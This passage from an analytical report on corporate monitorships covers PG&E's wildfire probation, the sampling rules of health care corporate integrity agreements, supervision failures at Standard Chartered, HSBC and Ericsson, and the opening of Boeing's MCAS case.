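On wildfires, the monitor called progress inadequate, although some of the measurements had improved.

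| Monitor's measure | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees that met the standard after enhanced clearance | 98.6% (fall) | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Share of enhanced clearance done on the riskiest tenth of lines | 18.6% | 6.3% | 82.8% |
| Distribution poles and similar structures with a physical fault that PG&E's inspectors had missed | 12% | 48% (only 94 checked) | 27% |

In 2020 PG&E exceeded its state-approved target for miles of enhanced tree clearance. But it did so little of the work on the riskiest lines that choosing lines at random would have been better. After the monitor raised the problem and a new chief risk officer took charge, PG&E moved most of the work to the most dangerous areas. Even so, the monitor estimated that crews missed about 60,000 trees in high-risk areas in 2021, because a small error rate still leaves many dangerous trees in a territory that large. PG&E had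 largely met the state's targets while its equipment kept starting fires, so the monitor urged policymakers to consider changing the rules.

PG&E's *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021) called the company's grid "fundamentally safer" and attributed much of the continuing danger to a changing climate. Officially designated high-risk areas had grown from about 15 percent of the company's territory in 2012 to more than half. Its annual spending on tree work had risen from about $440 million in 2017 to $1.4 billion. Alsup replied that drought had made the fires worse but had not started them, and that it was a reason to clear trees faster.

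### Wildfires as a measure of reform

Neither deaths nor acres burned is a good measure of what the supervision of PG&E's power lines achieved. Of the 111 people who died, 106 died in the 2017 fires and the Camp Fire, before Alsup imposed any wildfire conditions, and only five died in later fires. That drop suggests the supervision worked, but the later Kincade, Zogg and Dixie fires burned about 1.1 million of the nearly 1.5 million acres in Alsup's total. Each result depends mainly on one very large fire, and wind, drought and luck affect how far a fire spreads.

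The inherited backlog also makes the number of fires hard to interpret. Suppose a utility starts with 100,000 dangerous trees, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire in a given year. It should expect ten fires a year. If it removes half the trees but a drought doubles the risk from each of the others, it should still expect ten. A judge who counted only fires would see no improvement, even though the utility would have expected twenty without removing the trees.

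Harmful outcomes still matter, because without the fires PG&E's record of meeting state targets would have looked reassuring. A better measure would compare PG&E with other California utilities on ignitions per mile of live line, on days with similar wind and dryness. It would include small fires, so one disaster would not dominate the result. By mid-July 2021, before the new settings, PG&E's raw ignition count was about 40 percent higher than in 2020, though the drought probably explains part of the increase. Alsup was right that PG&E remained dangerous, but the fires alone do not show that his supervision had achieved nothing.

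### The five-year limit

Alsup wanted the supervision to continue, but five years is the legal maximum for probation. According to the US Attorney's Office's *United States' Status Report* (2022), a judge can extend probation only if the original term was shorter than the maximum. Revoking PG&E's probation and sentencing the company again would probably not have helped, because probation terms run at the same time and PG&E would presumably have received credit for the five years already served.

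The prosecutors acknowledged that no binding precedent settled the question but declined to seek an extension, and Alsup would not impose one unless they asked. They also advised against a hearing on charges that PG&E had violated its probation by starting the Kincade and Zogg fires. No federal penalty seemed available, and state prosecutors were already pursuing PG&E for the same conduct. Catherine Sandoval, a former state utilities commissioner, called the decision not to hold a hearing "disappointing" in KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'*.

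The court imposed the longest term at the start, so it could not later threaten to extend it. A three-year term that the judge could lengthen to five would have allowed the same total supervision and given PG&E a reason to improve sooner.

### PG&E after probation

Less than a week after probation ended, California awarded PG&E a safety certificate, which helps a utility recover the costs of catastrophic fires. PG&E had met the legal requirements, but the certificate does not mean a utility has taken every possible step to prevent fires, as Dalton notes in *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*.

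Outside monitoring also continued. When PG&E emerged from bankruptcy in 2020, the CPUC required the company's shareholders to pay for an independent safety monitor to succeed the federal one. The new monitor's term runs through 2027, so PG&E, like Volkswagen at first, has not had to sustain its reforms without supervision.

State agencies later made findings about fires and work from the probation years. The CPUC penalized PG&E $150 million for the Zogg Fire, and its staff proposed another $45 million for the Dixie Fire. Energy Safety (2024), the state office that reviews utilities' wildfire plans, found that PG&E had completed the large majority of the tasks in its 2021 plan and had reduced the scope and impact of power shutoffs. But the company had missed the plan's goals of reducing the potential for ignitions and the spread of wildfires.

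## Health care: measuring billing errors under corporate integrity agreements

Health care reviewers can measure remaining misconduct more directly than Siemens's monitor, who counted recommendations, or Carnival's auditor, who counted findings. Neither of those counts measured how much misconduct remained. A false claim for payment leaves a bill that reviewers can compare with the patient's medical record. They draw a random sample of the claims the government has paid and calculate what share of the money the company should not have received.

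### Oversight in place of exclusion

Medicare mainly insures Americans aged 65 and over, and Medicaid covers people on low incomes. The Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS-OIG) can exclude a company from both programs for submitting false claims or paying kickbacks. The programs then stop paying for anything the company supplies, orders or prescribes, and few hospitals could survive that loss. Under a corporate integrity agreement (CIA), HHS-OIG agrees not to exclude the company, and in return the company accepts oversight, normally for five years. Small practices sign a similar "integrity agreement", now usually for three years.

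A company convicted of a crime related to the programs cannot make this bargain, because the law requires the inspector general to exclude it. Companies usually sign a CIA alongside a settlement with the Justice Department. They typically do not admit liability in these settlements, according to HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements*. The Government Accountability Office's *Office of Inspector General's Use of Agreements* (2018) reports 652 agreements between July 2005 and July 2017, of which 619 came with such a settlement.

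The company must hire an independent review organization (IRO), an outside firm that tests the company's claims or other dealings. The company chooses the IRO, usually a firm of accountants, lawyers or consultants, and cannot pass the cost on to federal health programs. The inspector general keeps no list of approved firms but can generally reject the company's choice within 30 days and can ask for a replacement later, according to HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*.

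Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose collapse made prosecutors wary of indicting companies, was an independent review organization (IRO) for several health care providers. When the government suspended it from federal work, the inspector general let it finish its existing reviews but not take on new ones, as HHS-OIG's *Frequently Asked Questions Related to OIG Corporate Integrity Agreements* explains.

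An IRO paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. Random sampling limits the problem, since neither the company nor the IRO can pick the claims. The inspector general's staff also read the IRO's reports. HHS-OIG calls these employees "monitors", but they do little testing themselves. GAO found that staff had made site visits under only 155 of the 652 agreements, and that the visits typically lasted a day or a day and a half.

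### From 50 claims to 100

Until 2001, a single overpayment in a small first sample could oblige a company to pay for a much larger one. The inspector general then introduced a cheaper test, which some older agreements still use. The IRO draws 50 paid claims at random and compares what the company received for each with what it should have received. It then calculates:

error rate = net overpayment ÷ total amount paid for the sampled claims

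"Net" means the IRO may subtract underpayments. If the rate is below 5 percent, the review ends. If it is 5 percent or more, the IRO must draw a "full sample", large enough to estimate the overpayment across all the company's claims. It must also do a systems review, tracing each wrong claim back through coding and billing to find where the error arose.

Suppose the government paid $10,000 for the 50 claims, which was $620 too much. The error rate is 6.2 percent, so the company needs a full sample. The average overpayment is $12.40 per claim, counting correct claims as zero. Suppose also that the standard deviation, which measures how much the overpayments vary, is $40. The standard deviation would be close to that if four or five claims were each about $120 to $155 too high and the rest were correct.

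The older agreements ask for 90 percent confidence and 25 percent precision. This means that about nine in ten samples of the chosen size should give an average within 25 percent of the true one. The margin allowed here is 25 percent of $12.40, or $3.10. For a large number of claims, the standard formula gives a sample size of:

(1.645 × 40 ÷ (0.25 × 12.40))² ≈ 450 claims

The figure 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, in which 90 percent of results fall within 1.645 standard errors of the average. The first 50 claims can count toward the total, so the IRO would review another 400. If the company had 20,000 paid claims and the full sample had the same average, the company would repay 20,000 × $12.40, or $248,000. The 90 percent range would run from $186,000 to $310,000, but the company repays the middle figure.

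Companies with few errors can need large samples. In a $10,000 sample, ten claims that are each $50 too high produce a 5 percent error rate, and so does one claim that is $500 too high. The first pattern requires a full sample of about 180 claims, while the second requires more than 2,100, because the average error is harder to estimate from one large error. HHS-OIG acknowledged the problem and told companies to ask for guidance if the required sample size seemed unreasonable.

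Most current agreements instead require one random sample of 100 paid claims, with no error threshold. The company must repay any overpayment in the sample within 60 days. The IRO looks for the weakness that caused each overpayment, even when the error rate is only 1 percent. The IRO also estimates the overpayment across all claims, but the company decides whether Medicare's repayment rules require it to return that larger sum or to test more claims.

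The estimate is also less precise. With the same average and standard deviation, the margin on 100 claims is 1.645 × 40 ÷ √100, or $6.58. That is 53 percent of the average overpayment, about twice the margin that the older agreements allow.

### Missing records and late documents

If the company cannot find the records for a sampled claim, the independent review organization (IRO) must treat the entire payment as an overpayment and may not replace the claim with another. Otherwise a company could lower its error rate by losing the records of false claims. Suppose a sample contains 50 claims paid at $200 each, and 5 are entirely false. The error rate is 10 percent, but if the company could report those five files missing and substitute five correct claims, the rate would fall to zero. The rule can overstate the error rate of a hospital that gave proper care and lost the records, but without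 them nobody can confirm that the care took place.

A December 2024 agreement with the insurer Independent Health Association, published as HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement*, adds other safeguards. Medicare pays private insurers more for sicker members, so the independent review organization (IRO) checks whether medical records support the diagnoses of 100 members, chosen at random from a group the inspector general selects. The IRO must use the first random list it generates, so it cannot draw several and keep the one most favorable to the insurer. If it accepts more documents from the insurer after its initial review, it must record the date and explain why.

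These rules make it harder to prepare for a review the way Carnival's teams prepared ships before audits. But not every review measures reform. The first review at Independent Health covers diagnoses from 2022, two years before the agreement, so it can provide only a baseline.

### What small samples miss

If 2 percent of a company's claims are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 36 percent chance of containing no errors (0.98 to the 50th power), and a sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance. At that error rate, a company that submits 100,000 claims a year would have 2,000 wrong ones and could still get a perfect result. All 2,000 might come from one clinic that bills for imaginary patients, so a small sample is better at detecting a widespread coding mistake than a concentrated fraud.

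The 5 percent threshold also misclassifies some companies. If all claims are the same size and every wrong claim is entirely false, three wrong claims out of 50 trigger a full sample. A company with a true error rate of 10 percent would then avoid the full sample about 11 percent of the time, while a company with a true rate of 3 percent would have to pay for one about 19 percent of the time.

Small samples are even less suited to showing whether a company has improved. Suppose the company in the earlier example halves its errors over five years, so the average overpayment falls from $12.40 to $6.20 and the standard deviation from $40 to about $29. With 100 claims in the first year and 100 in the last, the margin of error on the difference is about $8 at 90 percent confidence. The $6.20 improvement is smaller than that, so the IRO could not distinguish it from chance. An 80 percent chance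 of detecting the change would require about 400 claims in each year. The reviews are therefore more useful for recovering money and finding faulty procedures than for measuring one company's reform.

### Kickbacks and off-label marketing

In a claims review, the IRO checks whether the patient needed the service and whether the company documented, coded and billed it correctly. A claim can pass all of these checks even if the company bribed the doctor who ordered the service. Under US law, a claim that results from an illegal kickback is false even if the patient needed the care.

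Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company, paid about $13 million in November 2026 over alleged kickbacks of this kind. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Quest Diagnostics, Inc. Pays over $13 Million to Settle Allegations* (2026), the company gave people who could send it business free suite seats at New York Giants games and other entertainment from 2013 to 2022. A blood test ordered by one of those guests would look normal in a claims sample.

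Off-label marketing means promoting a drug for a use that the Food and Drug Administration has not approved. Doctors may prescribe drugs for such uses, but companies generally may not promote drugs for them. A pharmacy usually submits the claim for payment, so the drug maker has no patient bills for an independent review organization (IRO) to sample. Even the prescription would not show whether a sales representative had influenced the doctor.

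Independent review organizations (IROs) at drug makers sample the company's own dealings. Contract clauses collected in Law Insider's *IRO Transactions Review* cover joint marketing, discounts and grants. At Jazz Pharmaceuticals, the IRO had to examine the company's arrangements with charities that help patients pay for drugs. These reviews can expose suspicious payments, but not what a sales representative told a doctor in private.

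To check for kickbacks, the inspector general uses an arrangements review. An arrangement is any dealing in which something of value passes between the company and a person or business that could refer patients to it or receive referrals from it. According to HCCA, an association of health care compliance officers, the IRO checks how the company approves and tracks its arrangements, then tests a random sample of them. The IRO also needs expertise in market prices, because an inflated fee can conceal a bribe.

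Suppose a hospital pays a heart surgeon $60,000 a year for advice. The IRO would check whether the hospital recorded a need for the advice before signing the contract, whether the fee matches the market rate and whether time records show the surgeon did the work. As in other transaction testing, the IRO samples from the company's own list, so it will miss a gift that nobody recorded. Quest received its stadium suites through a sponsorship agreement with the team, so an IRO that sampled only contracts with doctors would have missed them.

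Quest signed an earlier CIA in April 2009 (HHS-OIG, *Quest Diagnostics Incorporated Corporate Integrity Agreement*, 2009). If that agreement ran for the usual five years, the alleged gifts began during its final year. The company signed a new five-year agreement with the 2026 settlement.

### Small penalties and rare exclusions

The inspector general can fine a company that breaks its agreement. Independent Health faces penalties of up to $2,500 for each day the insurer fails to meet a requirement and up to $50,000 for each false certification. More serious violations count as a "material breach", for which the inspector general can exclude the company after all.

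For the agreements signed between July 2005 and July 2017, GAO counted 41 letters demanding penalties. The median demand was $18,000. The inspector general collected about $5.4 million, more than half of it from a single hospice company. That company received a record penalty of over $3 million because claims reviews and site visits had shown that it was not correcting its billing problems.

Officials told GAO that most companies complied and that late reports were the most common problem. Staff usually asked for missing information before demanding a penalty. This could explain why there were few penalties, but it does not show that the companies billed accurately, because a company can file every report on time and still have a high error rate.

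The inspector general excluded only four of the companies and practices that signed agreements in those years: an equipment supplier, a practice management company, a medical group and a national chain of dental clinics for children on Medicaid. None was a drug maker or a hospital. The dental chain received five breach letters between March 2012 and January 2014 before the inspector general excluded it in September 2014. The inspector general's office lists no penalties or exclusions for breaches between September 2021 and April 2025.

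A much larger case followed, involving Oglethorpe, which ran psychiatric hospitals. The company signed a corporate integrity agreement in January 2021 after a settlement over unnecessary admissions and free long-distance transport for patients. Its own consultants reviewed claims from three Ohio facilities in 2021 and 2022 and found overpayments. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oglethorpe Inc. and Top Executives Agree to Pay $32M*, the company and three executives knowingly kept the money. A nurse who had worked there sued in May 2022, and three other former employees later joined the case.

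In July 2025 Oglethorpe and the executives accepted a ten-year exclusion for violating the CIA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. The exclusion took effect in July 2026, two months after the department announced the $32 million settlement. No court has ruled on liability. If the allegations are true, the consultants found the errors and the company did nothing about them. The current 100-claim test carries a similar risk, because the company decides whether it owes more than the overpayments in the sample.

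### Drug makers with repeated agreements

Drug makers accounted for about 6 percent of the companies and practices in GAO's data but $11.8 billion of the $19.2 billion in related settlements. Some have signed more than one agreement. Pfizer, for example, signed CIAs in 2002, 2004 and 2009. The 2004 agreement followed off-label marketing of the epilepsy drug Neurontin by Warner-Lambert, which Pfizer had since bought. The 2009 agreement was part of a $2.3 billion settlement, largely over off-label marketing of the painkiller Bextra and other drugs.

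Critics argue that such companies can earn more from illegal marketing than they pay in settlements and compliance costs. The companies also have little reason to fear exclusion. If the inspector general excluded a large drug maker for the way it had sold one drug, patients in federal programs would lose coverage for all its drugs, including some with no good substitute. The inspector general is therefore reluctant to exclude such a company, and a further violation is likely to lead to a new fine and another CIA.

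HHS-OIG officials told GAO that repeated agreements were rare. They said the companies involved were generally large corporations with several divisions or sites, and that the agreements covered different parts of the business. GAO found 15 companies or practices with more than one agreement during the twelve years. The inspector general also extended five agreements beyond the standard five years because of new settlements. Similarly, in 2018 it amended the hospital chain Community Health Systems' 2014 CIA and extended it for three years, according to HHS-OIG (2018).

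These figures support the officials' claim that repeats are rare overall, but they do not rebut the critics' argument, which concerns a few very large companies. Fifteen is a small share of the total, but most agreements are with small practices, hospitals, nursing homes and other providers for which exclusion is a more realistic threat. The reply about separate divisions is somewhat persuasive for Pfizer's 2004 agreement, because the misconduct happened before Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert. It is weaker where the same senior managers set the sales targets and bonuses for every division.

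The threat of exclusion is less credible because carrying it out would harm many bystanders, as with Judge Seitz's threat to bar Carnival's ships from US ports. Critics of the CIA system have proposed narrower penalties, such as excluding only some of a company's products or holding its officers liable. Oglethorpe's exclusion is a partial example, because it also covered the company's founder, chief executive and chief operating officer. Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS-OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026) warns executives that such an exclusion can end their careers. An authority could exclude the managers of a large drug maker without stopping patients from getting its drugs.

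### Billing after an agreement ends

No published study seems to compare companies' billing before, during and after their agreements. The annual IRO reviews stop when the agreement does, so they cannot show whether any improvement lasted. Medicare's own payment data could support such a study, although researchers would also need to review medical records to tell legitimate claims from false ones.

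Researchers would also need a comparison group, because billing can change when Medicare changes its rules or increases its audits. Companies that settled without a CIA could provide one. GAO reported that in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 the inspector general took no further action in 260 cases with related settlements, but kept the right to exclude those companies later. Since 2014, the inspector general has generally sought CIAs only when the damage to federal programs exceeded $1 million, unless other risks justified one. Researchers could compare companies that caused damage just above and just below that amount, which should otherwise be fairly similar.

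The Independent Health agreement at least requires the insurer to write a "transition plan" on "whether and how" its compliance program will keep the required elements after the five years of oversight. This wording lets the insurer plan to drop some of them.

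## HSBC, Standard Chartered and Ericsson: failures found, hidden or kept confidential under supervision

A monitorship can correct a serious failure only if someone finds it and the authority in charge acts on it. At Standard Chartered, the monitor found faulty software, and the regulator restricted the bank's business until it fixed the problem. HSBC's monitor reported slow progress for years, yet prosecutors let the agreement end without a further penalty. Ericsson kept evidence from prosecutors, and no public document shows that its monitor found it.

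### The faulty rulebook at Standard Chartered

In 2012 Standard Chartered, a British bank, admitted that it had deleted information about Iranian customers from payment messages. Between 2001 and 2007 it had disguised about $250 billion in payments this way. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which licenses the bank's New York branch, fined it $340 million and installed a monitor for two years. The monitor was Ellen Zimiles of the consulting firm Navigant, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Standard Charter to Pay $300 Million to Settle Charges*.

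Zimiles tested the software that searched completed payments for signs of money laundering. The bank had a rulebook for its "detection scenarios", the patterns that should make the software raise an alert. She collected past payment data and tried to run the scenarios by following the rulebook (NYDFS, 2014). The rulebook did not match most of the scenarios in the software, which also contained errors or were incomplete. She would have missed these faults if she had only read the rulebook. Because of them, the software had missed many potentially high-risk payments, a large number of them from Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. The bank had not noticed because it had not tested the system adequately before or after introducing it.

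In August 2014 NYDFS fined the bank $300 million and extended the monitorship by two years. It also barred the New York branch from processing dollar payments for high-risk business customers in Hong Kong, and from opening dollar accounts for new customers without permission. These restrictions would last until the detection scenarios met a standard that Zimiles approved. They probably gave the bank a stronger reason to hurry than the fine did, because the bank owed the fine no matter how long the repairs took.

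Standard Chartered pointed out in *New York State Department of Financial Services' Consent Order* (2014) that this software was separate from its checks for payments that violate sanctions. Those checks had also failed. According to NYDFS's *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2019), the bank processed nearly 15,000 illegal payments for Iranian parties, worth more than $600 million, between November 2008 and July 2014. Most of that period came before the monitorship, but several dozen of the payments passed through New York as late as 2014.

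NYDFS attributed this discovery to its own investigation, which began in 2013, not to the monitor. Her original task was to examine the New York branch's anti-money-laundering controls, but the customers sent their instructions through online banking or by fax to the Dubai branch. Many of the faxes showed Iran's telephone code, +98. In 2010, employees suggested checking for the code, but a senior sanctions officer dropped the idea after business staff complained about the extra work. The bank did not block faxes from Iran until May 2014, and the change took less than a week.

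People inside the bank knew of the weakness long before the regulator did. In 2011 a compliance officer recommended reviewing 19 companies that banked in Dubai, but the branch reviewed only five. Two of the other 14 were responsible for about $100 million of the illegal payments. Meanwhile, the bank had assured NYDFS that it had greatly improved its sanctions controls. It paid another $180 million in 2019. By then, an outside consultant chosen by NYDFS was helping to complete the reforms promised in 2012 and 2014.

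### Five years of reports on HSBC

HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement in December 2012, after drug traffickers laundered about $881 million through its American bank. It paid $1.9 billion in penalties and, with the government's approval, hired Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor, as monitor.

Cherkasky's reports were confidential, but prosecutors summarized them for the court. An early update, reported in The Independent's *HSBC told to beef up anti-money laundering programme*, described HSBC's leaders as committed to reform but with "much work to be done". The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017) describes a more critical summary from April 2015. Cherkasky believed the bank was acting in good faith but progressing too slowly in some areas. Senior managers in one line of business had failed to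 cooperate properly with internal compliance reviews. A year later, prosecutors reported that he still saw "significant challenges", according to Business Recorder's *HSBC comes up short in money laundering vigilance*.

Cherkasky's team also had trouble getting access, according to people who spoke to BuzzFeed News. HSBC's Swiss staff told the team that it could not "dig around" in customers' accounts. In Sri Lanka the team had to promise not to examine politicians' accounts. In Hong Kong and mainland China, employees often became unavailable just before their interviews. The bank was not responsible for every obstacle; Chinese law enforcement agents, for instance, questioned one team member at his hotel.

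Near the end of 2017 the team wrote a long letter to the Justice Department listing the bank's failings. The letter has not been published, but two people familiar with it described it to BuzzFeed News, and one called it a "five-year compilation of errors". The team had hoped the letter would lead the department to prosecute HSBC or extend the monitorship, but the agreement expired that December and the government announced that HSBC had met its obligations. HSBC told shareholders that Cherkasky had found it was still not "adequately managing financial crime risk".

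Both statements could be true, since a bank can take every step an agreement requires and still have weak controls. Prosecutors may also have thought that ordinary bank regulators should handle the remaining work. But the department did not answer BuzzFeed News's detailed questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it disagreed with Cherkasky or accepted his findings and ended the agreement anyway.

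### Suspicious payments during the agreement

In 2020 journalists published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on leaked suspicious activity reports. Banks send these confidential reports to the US Treasury when a payment looks as if it might involve crime. ICIJ's *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine* draws on 73 reports that HSBC filed between 2012 and 2017.

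HSBC held accounts in Hong Kong for WCM, an investment company accused of being a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. HSBC's American compliance staff first reported WCM in October 2013, after finding the accusation through an internet search. They reported it again in February and March 2014, but the accounts stayed open. Later that March, US regulators obtained a court order to freeze WCM's money, but the company withdrew more than $7 million from HSBC over the following week. Its founder denies that it was a Ponzi scheme.

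In this case HSBC's control staff had detected the problem but had little power to close an account abroad. They also struggled to get basic information. When they asked who owned a Hong Kong company that had moved more than $581 million, colleagues there replied that the name was not available. ICIJ found 16 such shell companies, which had moved nearly $1.5 billion through HSBC in Hong Kong, some of it before the 2012 agreement.

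A suspicious activity report records a suspicion, not proof of a crime. HSBC files tens of thousands a year, and the leaked ones are not a random sample, so they cannot show how much criminal money passed through the bank or whether the amount fell. HSBC said it had increased its compliance staff from a few hundred to several thousand and was "a much safer institution" than in 2012. The leaks are better evidence that filing a report often changed nothing. The Treasury office that collects the reports receives more than two million a year from all banks, more than its staff can read.

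### What Ericsson withheld

Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company, signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2019 over bribery and false accounting in five countries. It promised to disclose everything it knew about the conduct under investigation and to promptly report any new evidence of bribery. Its monitor, Andreas Pohlmann, started work in June 2020.

The US Department of Justice's *Factual Basis for Breach* (2023) lists what the company had held back:

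- **Djibouti:** In a May 2011 email in Italian, one executive told another that the agent who had helped win a contract was a foreign official "in person". The agreed search terms would have found the email if Ericsson had run them in Italian. The company had already handed over other parts of the same email chain, but it did not produce this message until May 2021.
- **China:** In February 2018 a manager accused former executives of approving very large payments to agents who did little or no work. Ericsson's leaders immediately asked outside lawyers to investigate, but prosecutors did not receive the email until April 2021.
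- **Paper files:** Ericsson kept contracts and invoices in safes and locked cabinets in the basements of its headquarters, and some employees had known of relevant records there since 2015. Prosecutors received these in April 2021 too, along with the contents of two USB drives.
- **Iraq:** Two weeks before the agreement, Ericsson's lawyers told prosecutors by telephone about an internal investigation in Iraq but omitted key findings. The company completed its report on 11 December 2019, five days after prosecutors filed the agreement in court, and did not tell them the conclusions.

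Journalists made the Iraq findings public. Ericsson's internal report described suspicious payments, some of which might have reached the Islamic State group. Ericsson denies paying any terrorist organization. In February 2022 ICIJ, which had obtained the report, sent questions to Ericsson and the Justice Department. Ericsson then reviewed what its lawyers had disclosed in 2019 and gave prosecutors a fuller account. Prosecutors had known since November 2019 that an investigation existed, but their account of the breach mentions no request for its results before ICIJ sent its questions.

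Press reporting does not appear to have contributed to the Djibouti and China disclosures. In *Key details withheld, files locked in basements as Ericsson 'impaired' US investigation*, ICIJ credits its reporting with prompting the guilty plea. But the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2023) dates the first breach notice to 21 October 2021, four months before ICIJ's questions. Prosecutors sent that notice after Ericsson had produced the missing documents. They have not explained why the company produced them, though it had given the Djibouti email to a foreign authority a month earlier.

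Prosecutors' account of the breach does not mention Pohlmann either. He had completed three reviews by March 2023, but his reports are secret, so he may have raised concerns that never became public. His role also made him less likely to discover the breach. The US Department of Justice's *Independent Compliance Monitor* (2023), which set the terms for the rest of his work, required him to rely on the company's documents about past events where possible and not conduct his own inquiry into them. He did have to alert prosecutors if Ericsson withheld, without good reason, information he needed, but that duty is of little use when a monitor does not know the information exists.

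### The price of the breach

Ericsson pleaded guilty in March 2023 to the two conspiracy charges that prosecutors had deferred in 2019. It accepted a further penalty of $206,728,848, probation until June 2024 and an extra year of monitoring.

Prosecutors reached that figure by recalculating the fine for the original bribery. In 2019 Ericsson had paid $520,650,432, which was 15 percent below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. The bottom was therefore about $612.5 million. In 2023 prosecutors withdrew the discount and moved the fine to the middle of the range, $727,379,280, then subtracted what Ericsson had already paid. Losing the discount cost the company about $92 million, and the move to the middle of the range added about $115 million.

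The new penalty was large, but only about a fifth of the $1.06 billion that Ericsson had paid US authorities in 2019. Peter Reilly, a law professor, compared the two settlements to a "speeding ticket". His criticism is more convincing about the individuals involved than about the company, because the Justice Department says that the late disclosure of the Djibouti email prevented it from bringing certain charges against certain people. A company that hides evidence for long enough can protect its executives from prosecution, while its shareholders pay the later fine.

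Even so, prosecutors treated Ericsson more severely than most companies that fall short. *Why Ericsson DPA Breach Is Precedent-Setting* (Koukios and Maneval, 2023) cites a 2019 count of more than 500 deferred and non-prosecution agreements since 2000, of which only about a dozen had ended in a breach. The Justice Department has since declared Boeing in breach as well, but it usually extends the agreement instead. In 2016 it gave the German engineering company Bilfinger two more years after the monitor concluded that the company had not met the compliance requirements. Prosecutors could also have extended HSBC's agreement in 2017.

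Defense lawyers Koukios and Maneval think the Ericsson case set a precedent because the main failure was incomplete disclosure before the company signed its settlement. Earlier breaches had involved new misconduct or unfinished reforms. The precedent makes it riskier to hide evidence during settlement talks, but it could also discourage a company from admitting later that it had overlooked something. Prosecutors can reduce that risk by treating a prompt correction much more leniently than one made after a journalist calls.

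Pohlmann certified Ericsson's anti-corruption program on 28 March 2024, and the monitorship ended on 2 June, as Ericsson (2024) announced.

### The lawsuit over HSBC's report

Cherkasky's January 2015 report on HSBC nearly became public. Prosecutors had filed the agreement with John Gleeson, a federal judge, who approved it in 2013 on the condition that he could supervise how the parties carried it out. He later ordered prosecutors to give him the report, which was more than 1,000 pages long with its appendices. Hubert Dean Moore Jr., who had filed a complaint against HSBC with a consumer regulator, then asked to see the report.

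HSBC and the government gave four reasons for keeping the monitor's report secret, and Gleeson (2016), in *Memorandum and Order*, answered each. One was that employees would stop speaking openly to the monitor. Gleeson proposed to remove identifying details, and noted that the monitor's team had interviewed more than 300 people for the American review alone. Another reason was that criminals would use the report as a "road map" to the bank's weak points. Gleeson replied that much of the report was too general or out of date to help a money launderer, and that he could black out the rest.

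He gave little weight to their third argument, that publication would make future monitors less effective, because the government had chosen to file a criminal case in open court. He accepted the fourth, that foreign regulators might withdraw their cooperation if the monitor broke his assurances to them, so he kept five of the six appendices sealed and planned to remove country names from the rest. Cherkasky thought a redacted version could be produced without harming his work, but warned that it would differ materially from the original.

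The appeals court reversed Gleeson's order in July 2017 on grounds separate from these arguments for secrecy. It held that a judge has no general power to supervise a deferred prosecution agreement unless there are signs of impropriety, and that slow reform at the bank was not such a sign. The report was therefore not relevant to any decision Gleeson had to make, so the public's right to see court documents did not cover it. The judges left open whether a request under the Freedom of Information Act would succeed.

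Public access to a monitor's report therefore depends heavily on the legal route used to resolve the case, and much less on the seriousness of the misconduct or the public's interest in the reforms. The appeals court distinguished HSBC's case from an earlier one about jails in Erie County, New York, where compliance reports were public because a judge oversaw the settlement. Judge Seitz could likewise publish the reports on Carnival because she was supervising a convicted company.

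### Publishing outcomes

The case for confidentiality is strongest for particular details, and it justifies redacting a monitor's report but not hiding its conclusions. Publishing the exact rules that trigger a bank's alerts would help criminals avoid them, and naming an employee who criticized a manager could expose that person to retaliation. The terms for Ericsson's monitor also cite competitive business information, as Siemens did when it tried to keep its reports secret.

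Experience at other companies weakens the broader claims. Carnival's monitor thought that employees became more willing to talk after the court published his reports. In 2014, while Standard Chartered's software was still missing suspicious payments, NYDFS announced the fault and named the places many of the payments came from. It did not publish the detection rules, and it restricted the customers who posed the greatest risk. A regulator can therefore disclose a serious weakness without telling criminals how to exploit it.

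Veronica Root Martinez, the law professor who proposed a legal privilege for monitors, has also argued for public reporting of monitorships' outcomes. The two proposals are compatible because a privilege could protect what employees tell a monitor while the public learns the monitor's conclusions. At HSBC, a short public statement could have covered whether Cherkasky considered the controls adequate, which of his recommendations remained unfinished and why prosecutors ended the agreement anyway. Prosecutors would then have had to defend their decision while the agreement was still in the news, almost three years before the FinCEN Files appeared.

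Publication would have helped less at Ericsson, unless Pohlmann knew more than the public record suggests. Ericsson's employees and lawyers knew about the missing evidence, so finding it sooner would have required one of them to come forward or an investigator with the power to search the basement.

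## Boeing and the shift away from monitors since 2025

Since 2021 the American aircraft maker Boeing has twice promised federal prosecutors that it would reform, both times without an independent monitor. Prosecutors concluded that it had broken the first promise and proposed a settlement that included a monitor, but a judge rejected it, partly because Boeing would have had a say in choosing the monitor. The case ended in 2025 with an agreement that lets Boeing propose its own consultant. By then the Justice Department had become reluctant to impose monitors on any company.

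### A company that reported on itself

The original crime concerned pilot training. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS would activate only in a rare high-speed maneuver, then extended it to nearly the whole speed range. In November 2016 a Boeing technical pilot discovered the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admits in the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) that the two then hid the change from the FAA group that sets pilot training, although other FAA staff knew of it. Boeing wanted the group to require only a computer course, because simulator training would have made the plane less attractive to airlines. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed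 346 people.

In January 2021 Boeing signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement and paid a penalty of $243.6 million. It had to build a fraud-prevention program and report on its own progress. On 5 January 2024, two days before the term ended, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel without creating the required record.

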